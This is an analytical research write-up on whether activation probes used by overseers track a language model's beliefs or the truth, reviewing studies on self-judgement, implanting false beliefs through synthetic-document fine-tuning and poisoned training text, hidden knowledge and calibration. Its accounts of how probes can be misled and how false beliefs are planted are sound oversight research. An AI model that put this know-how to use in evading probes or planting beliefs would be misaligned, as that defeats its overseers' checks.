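An AUROC of 0.222 doesn't mean that the correctness direction has lost all information about correctness. Lu also fitted an equation to all four groups of answers, comparing only answers to the same question. For Llama's transfer from mathematics to films, it gives the score on the correctness direction as

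score = question's baseline + 0.211*o* + 0.554*s* − 0.085*os*

where *o* is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *s* is 1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. Leaving out the baseline, the four groups score as follows:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Right, endorsed | 0.68 |
| Wrong, endorsed | 0.43 |
| Right, rejected | −0.26 |
| Wrong, rejected | −0.85 |

Right answers score higher than wrong ones that received the same verdict from the model, by 0.25 among endorsed answers and 0.59 among rejected ones. But the verdict affects the score much more than correctness does. An overseer who accepted every answer scoring above zero would, on average, accept wrong answers that the model had endorsed and turn down right answers that it had rejected.

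In all eight transfers, correctness raised the score on both directions, and self-judgement raised it more. Lu's experiments therefore support the claim that these probes mostly follow the model's judgement of its own answers, but not the stronger claim that they contain nothing about the truth.

### Ruling out other explanations

To check whether any direction would have produced these results, given how the answers fell into the four groups, Lu shuffled the training labels 100 times and tried 100 pairs of random directions. In every transfer, the real difference between the two AUROCs was outside the range containing 95 per cent of the results from these controls.

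The probes might also have picked up answer length, since wrong mathematics answers can be longer, or the probability the model assigned to its own wording. When Lu matched correct answers the model rejected with wrong answers it endorsed on length, the difference was still at least 0.198. After a statistical adjustment for both length and probability, the difference ranged from 0.180 to 0.751. It ranged from 0.130 to 0.748 when Lu estimated the directions only from differences between two answers to the same question, which cancels out anything about the question.

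Lu then tested the directions on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, without fitting anything on either. The self-judgement direction's AUROC was above 0.5 in all 16 tests (0.544 to 0.823), and the correctness direction's was below 0.5 in all 16 (0.206 to 0.487). The difference disappeared in one test, OLMo's transfer from films to TruthfulQA, when Lu adjusted for the answer's letter and probability. These tests are also more artificial, because Lu inserted each answer option into the model's reply instead of letting the model choose one.

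Models may simply be biased toward answering "yes". To check, Lu replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters X and Y, and swapped their meanings half the time. The difference remained positive in all 16 tests, but four of the tests were inconclusive because their test sets each contained only 13 or 4 correct answers that the model had rejected.

### How far the result reaches

The main limit is that Lu used only questions that each model had answered both correctly and incorrectly within eight attempts. Ren and colleagues would record "no belief" for a model that contradicted itself in this way. Self-judgement here measures a model's confident verdict on one answer, which may not reflect a settled belief about the question.

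The selection also leaves out cases where the model gives the same wrong answer every time and endorses it, which should worry an overseer most. A probe might do worse on these cases because nothing in the model's behaviour points to the right answer, but Lu's data can't show whether it does. The data also don't show how often conflict cases occur in ordinary use.

A model's judgement of its own answer is also an imperfect measure of what it believes, even for a single answer. Llama rejected two thirds of its correct answers about films, and Qwen2.5-7B endorsed three quarters of its wrong answers in mathematics. Differences that large probably reflect how readily each model approves of its own work as well as what it believes. Lu acknowledges that these judgements may partly reflect familiarity, fluency or a habit of answering in a certain way.

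Finally, all the directions are differences between average activations, and the models have at most 14 billion parameters. A nonlinear probe might follow correctness better, but Lu didn't test one.

### Implanting a false belief

The conflict cases so far relied on mistakes the models already made. By implanting a false belief, an evaluator can choose the mistake and compare the model before and after. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic document fine-tuning was the most effective way to do this. It teaches a model a false claim by training it to predict text, which is roughly how the model learnt everything else.

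The method starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. Another model then proposes types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, proposes specific documents of each type, and writes and revises them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the false claim when answering unrelated questions.

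The researchers implanted 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility. The most plausible described events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data could contradict them. The next level was false versions of recent events that the training data covered, followed by subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The least plausible claims contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

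For comparison, the researchers gave an untrained copy of the model the most persuasive of 20 system prompts asserting the claim. Both versions used most of the claims in practical tasks and in rough estimates of related quantities. But the trained model mostly kept the claim, while the prompted one often dropped it, when the researchers said that it had just learnt something false and should rely on common sense, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Trained beliefs in the least plausible claims were also fragile. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, letting the trained model reason for longer made almost no difference.

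### What truth probes did with implanted beliefs

Slocum and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge. For each implanted claim, they applied the probe to a statement giving the implanted answer and a statement giving the real answer. They counted the probe as inverted only if it classified the implanted statement as true and the real one as false.

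The probe's classifications were inverted most of the time for every class of claim except the least plausible. Although the probe's training labels were all correct, where the model had acquired a false belief, the probe's output matched that belief. This fits Lu's result and comes from a quite different kind of conflict between belief and truth.

However, persuasive prompts inverted the probe too, even though the prompted model often abandoned the claim when challenged. If belief means what a model treats as true across contexts, the probe followed something less stable, perhaps what the model was taking for granted in that conversation. This is hard to reconcile with the role-play experiments of Sturgeon and colleagues, in which training a model to speak as a historical character barely changed the probe's score. The prompts may have had more effect because they presented the claim as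 fact, while the character was only giving his opinion.

The researchers then tried to build a probe that would resist the implanted beliefs. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects that they hadn't trained the model on. They fitted each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, with correct labels, and tested it on the remaining one. They needed the implanted true facts as a control, because without them the probe could have succeeded by recognising anything the model had learnt from synthetic documents.

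This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but it missed all those about events after the training data ends and three of the five about recent events. Its successes don't prove that the model internally disbelieved the claims. The researchers found that part of the probe responded to how normal a text seemed, and their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe may have been using that difference.

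Probes may also detect falsehood more easily in implanted beliefs than in natural mistakes. A model taught to bake at 450°F was first trained on thousands of recipes that give 350°F, and some trace of them may survive. The probe failed when nothing in the original training contradicted the claim. A model that has been wrong about something from the start could well be closer to this second case.

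### Beliefs that shift with the training data

Training data taken from the web can contain falsehoods, even if nobody is likely to implant false beliefs in a deployed model with such care. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) studied what happens when a model keeps training on text that repeats an error. They generated articles, forum posts and captions that confidently contradicted well-known facts, for example by saying that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. They then continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on different mixtures of true and false text about 52 such facts.

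When 10 per cent of the text was false, the models gave the false answer on 21 to 28 per cent of the questions. At 50 per cent, most models gave it on more than 60 per cent of them, and at 90 per cent or more, the models gave it on 79 to 91 per cent. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. As the share of false text rose, the share of ambiguous answers fell, from 35 to 15 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model, so the models seem to have switched from one definite answer to another rather than become generally confused.

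The researchers measured belief by comparing the log-likelihoods of the two answers, that is, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives them:

Δ*LL* = *LL*(correct answer) − *LL*(incorrect answer)

Suppose a model gives "puck" a probability of 0.60 and "ball" 0.05. Then Δ*LL* is ln(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5. If further training changes the probabilities to 0.10 and 0.70, Δ*LL* falls to about −1.9, and the researchers would say the belief has flipped.

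They also used the logit lens, a technique that reads a provisional next word from each layer, to see how this preference developed. For one question, about zebras, the retrained model favoured the right answer until about layer 9 and then switched. For another, about cheetahs, the right answer stayed ahead until about layer 26. A probe might therefore give different readings of the same altered belief depending on which layer it reads. But these are only two examples, and the researchers didn't train a truth probe.

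Their results also show why a flipped answer is weak evidence of a flipped belief. In a check of ten question formats, answers to the fill-in-the-blank and true/false versions flipped with only 10 per cent false text, while the answer to the direct question flipped only at 100 per cent. At high levels of false text, the model sometimes copied the chatty style of the false posts along with the error. Δ*LL* measures what a model is likely to write, so it can't distinguish a change in belief from a new writing habit. An evaluator using such models to test a probe would have to check each claim in several formats and in tasks that depend on it.

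### A probe can't vouch for itself

Researchers who implant false beliefs in models use probes to help decide whether they have succeeded. Slocum and colleagues write in a summary of their work that if a truth probe classifies the implanted claims as false, this suggests that the model still "knows" they are false, and if the probe classifies them as true, this suggests that the model genuinely believes them.

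That inference assumes the probe reads belief, so an overseer can't use the inference to show that the probe reads belief. If "believed" just means "classified as true by the probe", every probe tracks belief perfectly, even one that responds to sentence length.

Suppose an evaluator implants 100 false claims and finds from the model's behaviour alone that it has adopted 70 of them. The evaluator then runs three probes, with these illustrative results:

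| What the probe follows | Reads as true, of 70 adopted claims | Reads as true, of 30 claims not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 65 | 4 |
| Truth | 4 | 2 |
| Exposure to the documents | 65 | 28 |

The behavioural measure distinguishes the three probes. Without it, the evaluator would know only that the probes classified 69, 6 and 93 claims as true, and might conclude that the third had detected the most beliefs.

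Models adopt plausible claims more easily, so a probe that responds to plausibility could produce the same pattern as one that follows belief. Researchers can check for this by also running the probe on the model before implanting the claims. The claims were equally plausible then, so plausibility cannot explain a change in the probe's readings on the adopted claims.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) acknowledge in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that their own work is open to the objection that behaviour doesn't prove belief either. Synthetic document fine-tuning normally requires a separate training run for each set of claims, so they trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a tag stating the fact. They wanted the model to believe any new fact placed in the tag, which would make cases where belief and truth differ easy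 to produce for testing probes. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that used the fact without mentioning the tag rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. Under pressure, the model held these facts less firmly than a model trained only on the fact in question.

A model could behave this way just because it had learnt to go along with the tag, so the researchers also used an internal measure. The Jacobian lens converts activations from the middle layers into the words they point towards, and the researchers counted words such as "false" and "wrong". A false fact in the tag raised the count in the original model, but in the trained model the count was no higher for a false fact than for a true one.

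Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning the tag. The belief rate rose further, but this reward was almost the same as their measure of belief, so the model might have learnt to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. They accept that this makes the measure harder to trust. An overseer who trained a model until it passed a probe would have the same problem with the probe.

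No single measure settles what a model believes, but the circularity doesn't rule out testing a probe. Neutral answers, self-judgement, use in other tasks and resistance to challenge can each mislead, but they tend to do so for different reasons. Cases where all four agree can be used to test a probe because they were chosen without consulting it. If the probe passes, its readings are some evidence in cases where the behaviour is unclear, much as a thermometer that is right in melting ice and in boiling water can be trusted somewhat in between. A second internal measure, such as the Jacobian lens, adds some support, but it works from the same kind of activations and could share the probe's errors.

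### A short protocol

1. Fix the rule for belief before running the probe, using neutral answers, self-judgement and use in other tasks. Set aside claims on which these conflict, and report how many there were.
2. Take the correct answers from a source that doesn't depend on the model, and sort the model's answers into the four groups. Include questions that it gets wrong every time, which Lu's selection left out.
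3. Fix the probe, its layer and its threshold, then test it on at least one subject that played no part in choosing them.
4. Add implanted false claims, implanted true claims and claims left alone, with the probe's readings before and after the implanting. Include some falsehoods that only a prompt asserts, to see whether the probe moves when the belief hasn't.

The smaller of the two conflict groups limits how much the test can show. For a probe that is guessing, the standard error of the AUROC between groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ independent answers is

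√((*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1) / (12 × *n*₁ × *n*₂))

With 100 answers in each group, the standard error is about 0.04, so a guessing probe would score between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95 per cent of the time. One of Lu's inconclusive tests had groups of 13 and 454. For that test the range is about 0.34 to 0.66, even though it had more than twice as many answers in total.

The evaluator should report two AUROCs, both with correct answers as the positive class. The first compares correct answers the model rejects with incorrect answers it endorses, and shows whether truth or belief affects the probe's scores more. The second compares correct and incorrect answers that the model endorses.

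| Right-but-rejected against wrong-but-endorsed | Right against wrong, both endorsed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | About 0.5 | Follows belief, with no sign that it can detect honest mistakes |
| Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Mostly follows belief but carries some information about mistakes |
| About 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Follows belief and truth about equally |
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Follows truth more than belief |
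| About 0.5 | About 0.5 | No evidence that it follows either |

The second AUROC is more useful in practice because the overseer needs to know which of the answers the model endorses are wrong. A model that reports its beliefs faithfully endorses nearly everything it says, so the overseer will seldom see a correct answer that the model rejects.

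## Finding out which mistakes a probe can correct

Whether a probe can help with an unintended error depends on why the model made it. If the error comes from a mistaken belief, a probe that follows belief will repeat it. But not every unintended error has this cause. A person can add two numbers correctly and then miscopy the total. If something similar happens in a model, the activations may still carry the right answer, and a probe could recover it.

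Whether a probe can correct a mistake also depends on the question. On a yes/no question, a probe that flags the model's answer as wrong also supplies the right one. If the question is who wrote a certain book, a flag gives the overseer a reason to distrust the answer but no better answer.

### Four kinds of unintended error

| Why the answer is wrong | What the model holds | What a probe might do |
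|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Little or nothing about the subject | Flag the answer, without supplying a better one |
| The model learned a falsehood | The wrong answer, stored much like a fact | Usually agree with the wrong answer |
| The model encodes the right answer but doesn't use it | The right answer, or part of it | Flag the answer and perhaps recover the right one |
| The model is unsure | Weak support for several answers | Flag the answer, and sometimes rank the candidates better than the output does |

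These kinds overlap. A model that never learned a fact will often be unsure as well, though it may also guess with confidence.

Unused answers are hard to classify as either misreports or honest mistakes. If the model gives the right answer when asked in other ways, its error is an unintended misreport, and a probe that reads belief should detect it. If the right answer never appears in the model's behaviour, it isn't a belief in the sense used here, and only a probe that picks up something besides belief could recover it.

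### Reading the right sum behind a wrong one

Some of the clearest evidence that a probe can find the right answer when a model outputs a wrong one comes from a small model doing addition. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave sums such as 327 + 471 to a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and recorded the activations at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer. They collected 800 sums, about half of which the model got wrong, and trained probes on 70 per cent of them to predict the first digit of the correct total.

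In the last layers, the best probes identified the correct digit more than 90 per cent of the time. The model got only about half the sums right, so a probe that only detected the model's upcoming answer would have been right about half the time. Even if the best probes made no mistakes on the sums the model got right, they must still have been right on roughly 80 per cent of those it got wrong. Other probes predicted the model's own answer about as accurately, so the same activations seem to have carried information about both digits.

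The form of the probe made a large difference. A probe that treated the digit as a linear function of the activations failed. One that projected the activations onto a plane and read the digit from their angle, like the hand of a clock, did about as well as a small neural network.

However, a probe might reach these figures without reading the correct total from the activations. The activations also carry the two numbers being added, so the probe could read those and do the addition itself. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, early in the model, where a small neural network could identify each digit of the two numbers with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy. A probe that could add should have produced the correct total there too, but the probes did so reliably only at later layers.

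The researchers take this as evidence that the probes aren't simply adding the two numbers. They think it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information that the model fails to decode, and they don't claim that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer. Even the weaker conclusion isn't quite secure, because the later layers might arrange the two numbers in a way that makes them easier for a probe to add.

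### Checking whether the probe has learned the task itself

A control task is a more direct check. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same activations, but with the answers to a made-up task that takes about as much computation and that there is no reason to expect the model to do. For these sums, the made-up task could be to reverse the digits of the second number before adding. For 327 + 471, the real total is 798, so the original probe should answer 7. The control total is 327 + 174 = 501, so the control probe should answer 5.

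A probe that has learned to add should do well on both tasks, while one that reads a total the model has computed should do well only on the real one. The difference between the two accuracies is often called selectivity. For example, if a probe scores 92 per cent on the real sums and 15 per cent on the made-up ones, it is probably reading the model's total. If it instead scores 85 per cent on the made-up ones, it is probably doing most of the computation itself, so its accuracy is poor evidence about what the model has computed.

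A probe that does its own arithmetic might still be useful to an overseer, but only on problems simple enough for a small classifier to solve. A control task can't show whether the probe tracks the model's belief or the truth, since the model could have computed either one.

Detecting an error was also much easier than repairing it. Sun and colleagues trained an error detector on bare sums and applied it to 685 steps from the model's solutions to addition word problems. It flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were real errors. They then told the model that each flagged step looked wrong and asked it to redo the step. The best wordings of this request corrected about 21 of the 178 errors and left all 22 of the wrongly flagged steps unchanged.

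### When the right answer is in the prompt

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, studied a purer case of failing to use information, which they call procedural hallucination. The model gives a wrong answer even though the prompt contains the right one. In one task, the prompt gives one label the value "apple" and another the value "banana", with filler text between them that repeats "banana", and then asks for the first label's value. In another, the prompt gives a single label several values in turn and asks for the earliest.

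The researchers trained a linear probe on the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B to identify the right word among about 50 candidates, and tested it on trials where the model had answered with a wrong candidate. They measured filler length in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Task | Filler | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on these errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 256 tokens | 20.0% | 73.9% |
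| Two labels | 512 tokens | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| One label, several values | 256 tokens | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| One label, several values | 512 tokens | 0.0% | 12.4% |

Every row is well above the 2 per cent expected from guessing among 50 candidates, but that baseline seems too lenient. A probe that identified the two words the prompt had assigned to labels, but picked between them at random, would be right half the time. The 73.9 per cent result is comfortably above that, which is good evidence that the activations distinguished the right word from the other. The 39.0 per cent result could come from much vaguer information about the words in the prompt.

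A probe on the middle layer scored only 8.3 per cent in the most favourable setting. The researchers also copied activations from runs with harmless filler into runs where the model failed. Late attention layers, which bring in information from earlier in the text, tended to restore the right word, while other late components tended to push the model away from it. This suggests the failure happens close to the output.

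An overseer would seldom need a probe for errors like these, because anyone can look up the word in the prompt. The probes were also trained on trials from the same setting, with the correct word as the label. Repeating the correct pairing every 128 tokens worked far better. With 1,024 tokens of filler, it raised the model's score on the two-label task from 0 to 399 out of 400, but someone has to know which pairing to repeat.

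### Facts the model holds but doesn't state

Facts learned in training are a harder test because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. For each question, they pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate

*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

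*K* depends on how one scores the answers. A model has "hidden knowledge" of a set of facts if a score based on its activations gives a clearly higher average *K* than any score based on its output probabilities.

One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The question has two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, so pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs.

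| Score | Pairs ranked correctly | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 | 0.25 |
| Probability of judging the answer correct | 5 | 0.625 |
| Probe | 8 | 1 |

The probe ranked the answers perfectly, but its highest score was 0.465. An overseer who accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would have rejected all six.

The researchers repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it hadn't come up. The probe gave a higher average *K* than any output-based score in all 12 combinations of model and subject. Its average relative advantage was 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For about 7 per cent of questions, the model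 never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one.

When researchers label a model's answers as right or wrong, most of the right answers will be to questions the model knows and most of the wrong ones to questions it doesn't. A probe trained on these labels could succeed by learning whether the model knows the subject. Gekhman and colleagues instead used only questions that the model answered correctly when it chose the most likely word at each step. For each question, they paired the right answer with a wrong one that the model produced when they made its sampling more random. Since both answers belong to the same question, the probe can't tell them apart by the model's familiarity with the subject. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test whether this worked better than the ordinary method. A right answer can also be a lucky guess,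 though they chose subjects on which guessing is difficult.

Hidden knowledge improved the models' actual answers only a little:

| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's ordinary answer | 21.2% |
| The probe's favourite among 1,000 samples | 23.7% |
| The same, with the right answer always included | 32.0% |
| A perfect judge's choice among 1,000 samples | 44.3% |

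Using the probe corrected a net 2.5 answers in every 100, or about 3 per cent of the errors. The larger gain, to 32.0 per cent, requires someone to put the right answer on the list. The gap between 23.7 and 44.3 per cent probably includes many cases where the model was unsure or ignorant and produced the right answer by chance. The probe couldn't identify those answers as correct, presumably because the model had no knowledge for it to detect.

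### Asking for the facts separately

An overseer without access to activations can also look for knowledge that a model has but doesn't use. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. They also asked about the relevant facts directly. They call these questions "probes", but the questions are prompts, not classifiers trained on activations.

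In one simple example, the model has to choose whether Einstein or Fermi is the physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. A model that wrongly picks Einstein may well know who formulated special relativity. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of recent models, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent when the models had to work from the scientists' names alone. The models made many errors even when they answered the direct questions correctly.

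Hu and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which common associations in the training data outweigh the evidence in the prompt. The mathematics is less persuasive than the experiment because it assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates, which is close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain. The direct questions are still a simple way to separate ignorance from a failure to apply knowledge, but they show only that the language model can produce a fact when asked. It may not have retrieved that fact while it was choosing Einstein, in which case a probe on those activations couldn't correct the mistake.

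### Recall or truth

Probing a model and asking it directly don't always give the same answer, as Gekhman and colleagues note, citing 2023 work by Liu and colleagues. Disagreement alone doesn't show that the probe is closer to the truth, because the probe may be responding to something that merely tends to accompany right answers.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is what usually happens, and that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned. If a model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston and completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", it isn't recalling anything about her. But if it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it may be drawing on a real association between him and the city, just as it would if it correctly said he once taught there.

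To separate these errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of 12,293 completions by LLaMA-3-8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were association-driven errors and 7,381 were other errors. They then trained detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, with these AUROCs:

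| Detector | Model | Association-driven errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | LLaMA | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the last token | Mistral | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | LLaMA | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Probability of the answer | Mistral | 0.46 | 0.89 |

This is a problem for anyone trying to catch learned falsehoods. A detector could also look good on an ordinary test made up mostly of obscure facts, because association-driven errors made up only about 1 per cent of LLaMA's errors on the least popular subjects. They made up 29 per cent on the most popular subjects, which people probably ask about more often.

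Still, the results don't show that activations carry no information about truth. An AUROC of 0.69 is poor but above chance. The method of sorting also makes some of the similarity inevitable, because it selects errors in which the model relies on the subject as heavily as it does in correct answers. (Cheang and colleagues accept this for the flow of attention, but they found similar patterns in parts of the model that they hadn't used for sorting.)

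A more important limitation is that an association-driven error may not reflect a belief. A model that completes the sentence about Obama's birthplace with "Chicago" might output "Honolulu" if asked directly. This group could therefore include both learned falsehoods and cases where the model had learned the right answer but didn't use it, and the study doesn't separate them.

Cheang and colleagues also disagree with Gekhman and colleagues less than it seems. Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions, so their probes could succeed by detecting that the model lacked information about a subject. Gekhman and colleagues tried to remove this shortcut by training on two answers to the same question. The two studies are compatible if activations carry a strong signal of whether the model is recalling anything and a weaker one of which answer is right.

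### Whether the signal belongs to the model

A probe might also predict errors because some questions are hard for every model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus*. They gave two models the same questions and recorded both models' activations at the end of each question, before either had answered. They then trained a separate probe on each model's activations to predict whether the first model would answer correctly.

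Across five sets of questions, the model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. The researchers suspected this was because the models were usually both right or both wrong, as they were on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematics problems. They therefore looked separately at questions that only one model got right.

On these questions, probes on the model's own activations did better for facts but not for mathematics. The factual advantage was small, between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC averaged over layers on two of the question sets, in a comparison that included a larger 32-billion-parameter model. The published figures imply that the probes on the model's own activations scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions. Models may therefore have some private information about whether they know a fact, but such probes seem to succeed mostly by recognising difficult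 questions.

This doesn't contradict the arithmetic study. Sun and colleagues read the model's activations just before it wrote a total, but they didn't compare them with another model's. A different model's activations might have revealed the correct digit too. If so, the digit would still be correct, but the probe's success would be weak evidence that this model knew the correct digit when it wrote a wrong one.

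The made-up task tests whether the probe computes the answer itself. Using another model's activations is a useful additional control because it tests whether the signal is specific to the model being examined.

### Wrong outputs and wrong beliefs

These successes are consistent with Lu's finding that correctness probes mostly follow the model's judgement of its own answers, because a model can give a wrong answer without believing it. In that study, Llama rejected about nine in ten of its own wrong answers about films. A probe that followed self-judgement perfectly would catch all the rejected answers, and would look like a truth detector on a test set that contained mostly such answers.

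The *Inside-Out* results go slightly further, because the probe ranked answers better than the model's own judgement, measured as its probability of judging an answer correct. On the Volvo question, the model gave the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", and the wrong answer, "BMW Group", the same 0.98 probability of being correct, but the probe separated them. Lu kept only answers on which the model had given a confident verdict and tested the probes on a new subject, whereas *Inside-Out* trained and tested on the same four subjects.

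A probe plausibly helps most where the model has no firm verdict of its own, and on subjects like those the probe was trained on. Neither study tests this directly. If so, a probe can get below the belief-error floor, but seldom far below it on mistakes the model firmly endorses.

### Sorting errors before relying on a probe

An overseer can estimate how much a probe will help by testing the model on questions with known answers and finding out why it gets some of them wrong.

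| Check on a wrong answer | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the neutral question many times | The answers vary | The model is unsure or never learned the fact |
| Ask simpler questions about the same subject | The model gets these wrong too | It never learned the fact |
| Ask for the relevant facts separately, or restate them next to the question | The model now answers correctly | It had the information and didn't use it |
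| Reword the question and set tasks that depend on the answer | The same error keeps appearing | It learned a falsehood |

None of these checks is conclusive. A model can consistently make the same guess about a subject it hasn't learned, and restating a fact may give the model new information instead of helping it retrieve what it had already learned. The checks would also miss some right answers, such as those that the probe ranked first but the model never gave in 1,000 attempts. To find these, the overseer has to include the right answer among the candidates and see where the probe ranks it.

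The overseer should then measure the probe separately on each group, because an average can hide the differences. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The probe flags 80 per cent of errors of most kinds, but only 20 per cent of learned falsehoods. It also flags 10 per cent of right answers.

| Answers | Number | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 80 | 720 |
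| Wrong: never learned | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| Wrong: learned a falsehood | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong: right answer not used | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Wrong: unsure | 40 | 32 | 8 |

Using the probe cuts the error rate from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent, since 70 of the 790 answers the overseer accepts are wrong. But learned falsehoods make up more than half of the remaining errors, compared with a quarter of the original ones. The probe could also suggest a replacement for only a small share of the answers it flags, mainly the 24 where the model encoded the right answer.

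These proportions will differ between subjects. A model answering questions about obscure people may mostly make errors that a probe can flag, while a model that has learned a popular misconception may make errors that the probe repeats. The overseer can measure the proportions only on questions that people can already answer, and they may be different for harder questions.

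## What a reading is worth when a superhuman model is confidently wrong

An overseer most wants a probe for questions that nobody can answer, where she can't count or classify the model's errors. In the best case, the probe reads the model's beliefs and confidence perfectly, and the model knows more about the subject than she does. The probe would then expose every misreport, but the model could still believe something false. That remaining risk is the belief-error floor, and she can't measure it because she has no answer key.

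### A reading is worth as much as the model's calibration

A model is well calibrated if 90 per cent of the claims it believes with 90 per cent confidence are true, and likewise at every other level of confidence. When a perfect probe shows confidence *c* on a question of kind *k*, the overseer's own confidence in the claim should be

Pr(the claim is true | the model's confidence is *c* and the question is of kind *k*)

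If a probe perfectly reads a well-calibrated model's confidence in a claim as *c*, the claim has probability *c* of being true. But if only 70 per cent of the claims that a model holds with 95 per cent confidence are true, a claim with a perfect reading of 95 per cent has a 70 per cent chance of being true. The overseer could improve on that estimate if she knew something relevant that the model hadn't taken into account, but this is unlikely when the model knows more than she does.

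An overseer can measure a model's calibration only on questions she can check. Suppose, for illustration, that the model holds 400 checkable claims with about 95 per cent confidence, and 380 of them are true. Checking 4,000 claims would make her estimate more precise, but she would still have to assume that the estimate carries over to the questions she can't check.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that assumption. They asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to answer six sets of questions and state their confidence. On average the models were 88 per cent confident and right 79 per cent of the time. The models were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and nearly all were underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia.

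To vary difficulty while keeping the type of question the same, the researchers had the models guess the age at which a person died, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years, and the researchers calculated the true chance from American life tables. The models' confidence rose as the allowed error widened, but by less than the true chance did. When the guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34.2 per cent and the true chance was 9.6 per cent. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5 per cent and the true chance was 92.0 per cent.

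An overseer who measures calibration on easy questions would therefore trust the model too much on hard ones. But questions that people can't check aren't necessarily hard for the model, and the reasoning models in the study were much better calibrated. On the lifespan questions, their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the other models. A perfect probe might find a better-calibrated confidence inside the model than the one it states, but there is little sign of that so far. In the three models where the researchers could make the comparison, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers were calibrated about as well as its stated confidence, or slightly worse.

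Calibration does sometimes carry over. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), translating benchmark questions into Marathi changed the models' calibration only modestly. But a translated question is about as hard as the original, so this is an easier test than moving from questions people can check to questions they can't. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised domains and that people may trust a precise number too much, even when the model is well calibrated on average.

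### A contested claim

Suppose an overseer doubts a model's claim. She assigns an 80 per cent probability to being wrong herself, 15 per cent to the model misreporting its belief, and 5 per cent to the model being mistaken. The claim is true only if she is wrong, so she is initially 80 per cent confident in it. The perfect probe then shows that the model believes the claim.

| Explanation | Before the reading | After the reading |
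|---|---|---|
| The overseer is wrong and the claim is true | 80% | 94.1% |
| The model is misreporting | 15% | 0% |
| The model is mistaken | 5% | 5.9% |

The reading rules out a misreport, because a misreporting model wouldn't believe the claim. The other two explanations keep their relative probabilities, so the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.80/0.85, or about 94 per cent.

This is a large improvement, since the reading has removed three quarters of her reasons for doubt. But the remaining 6 per cent is entirely the chance that the model is mistaken, and reading the same belief again can't reduce it. The probe will show "believed" whether the overseer or the model is wrong, so the odds between them stay at 16 to 1 however many readings she takes.

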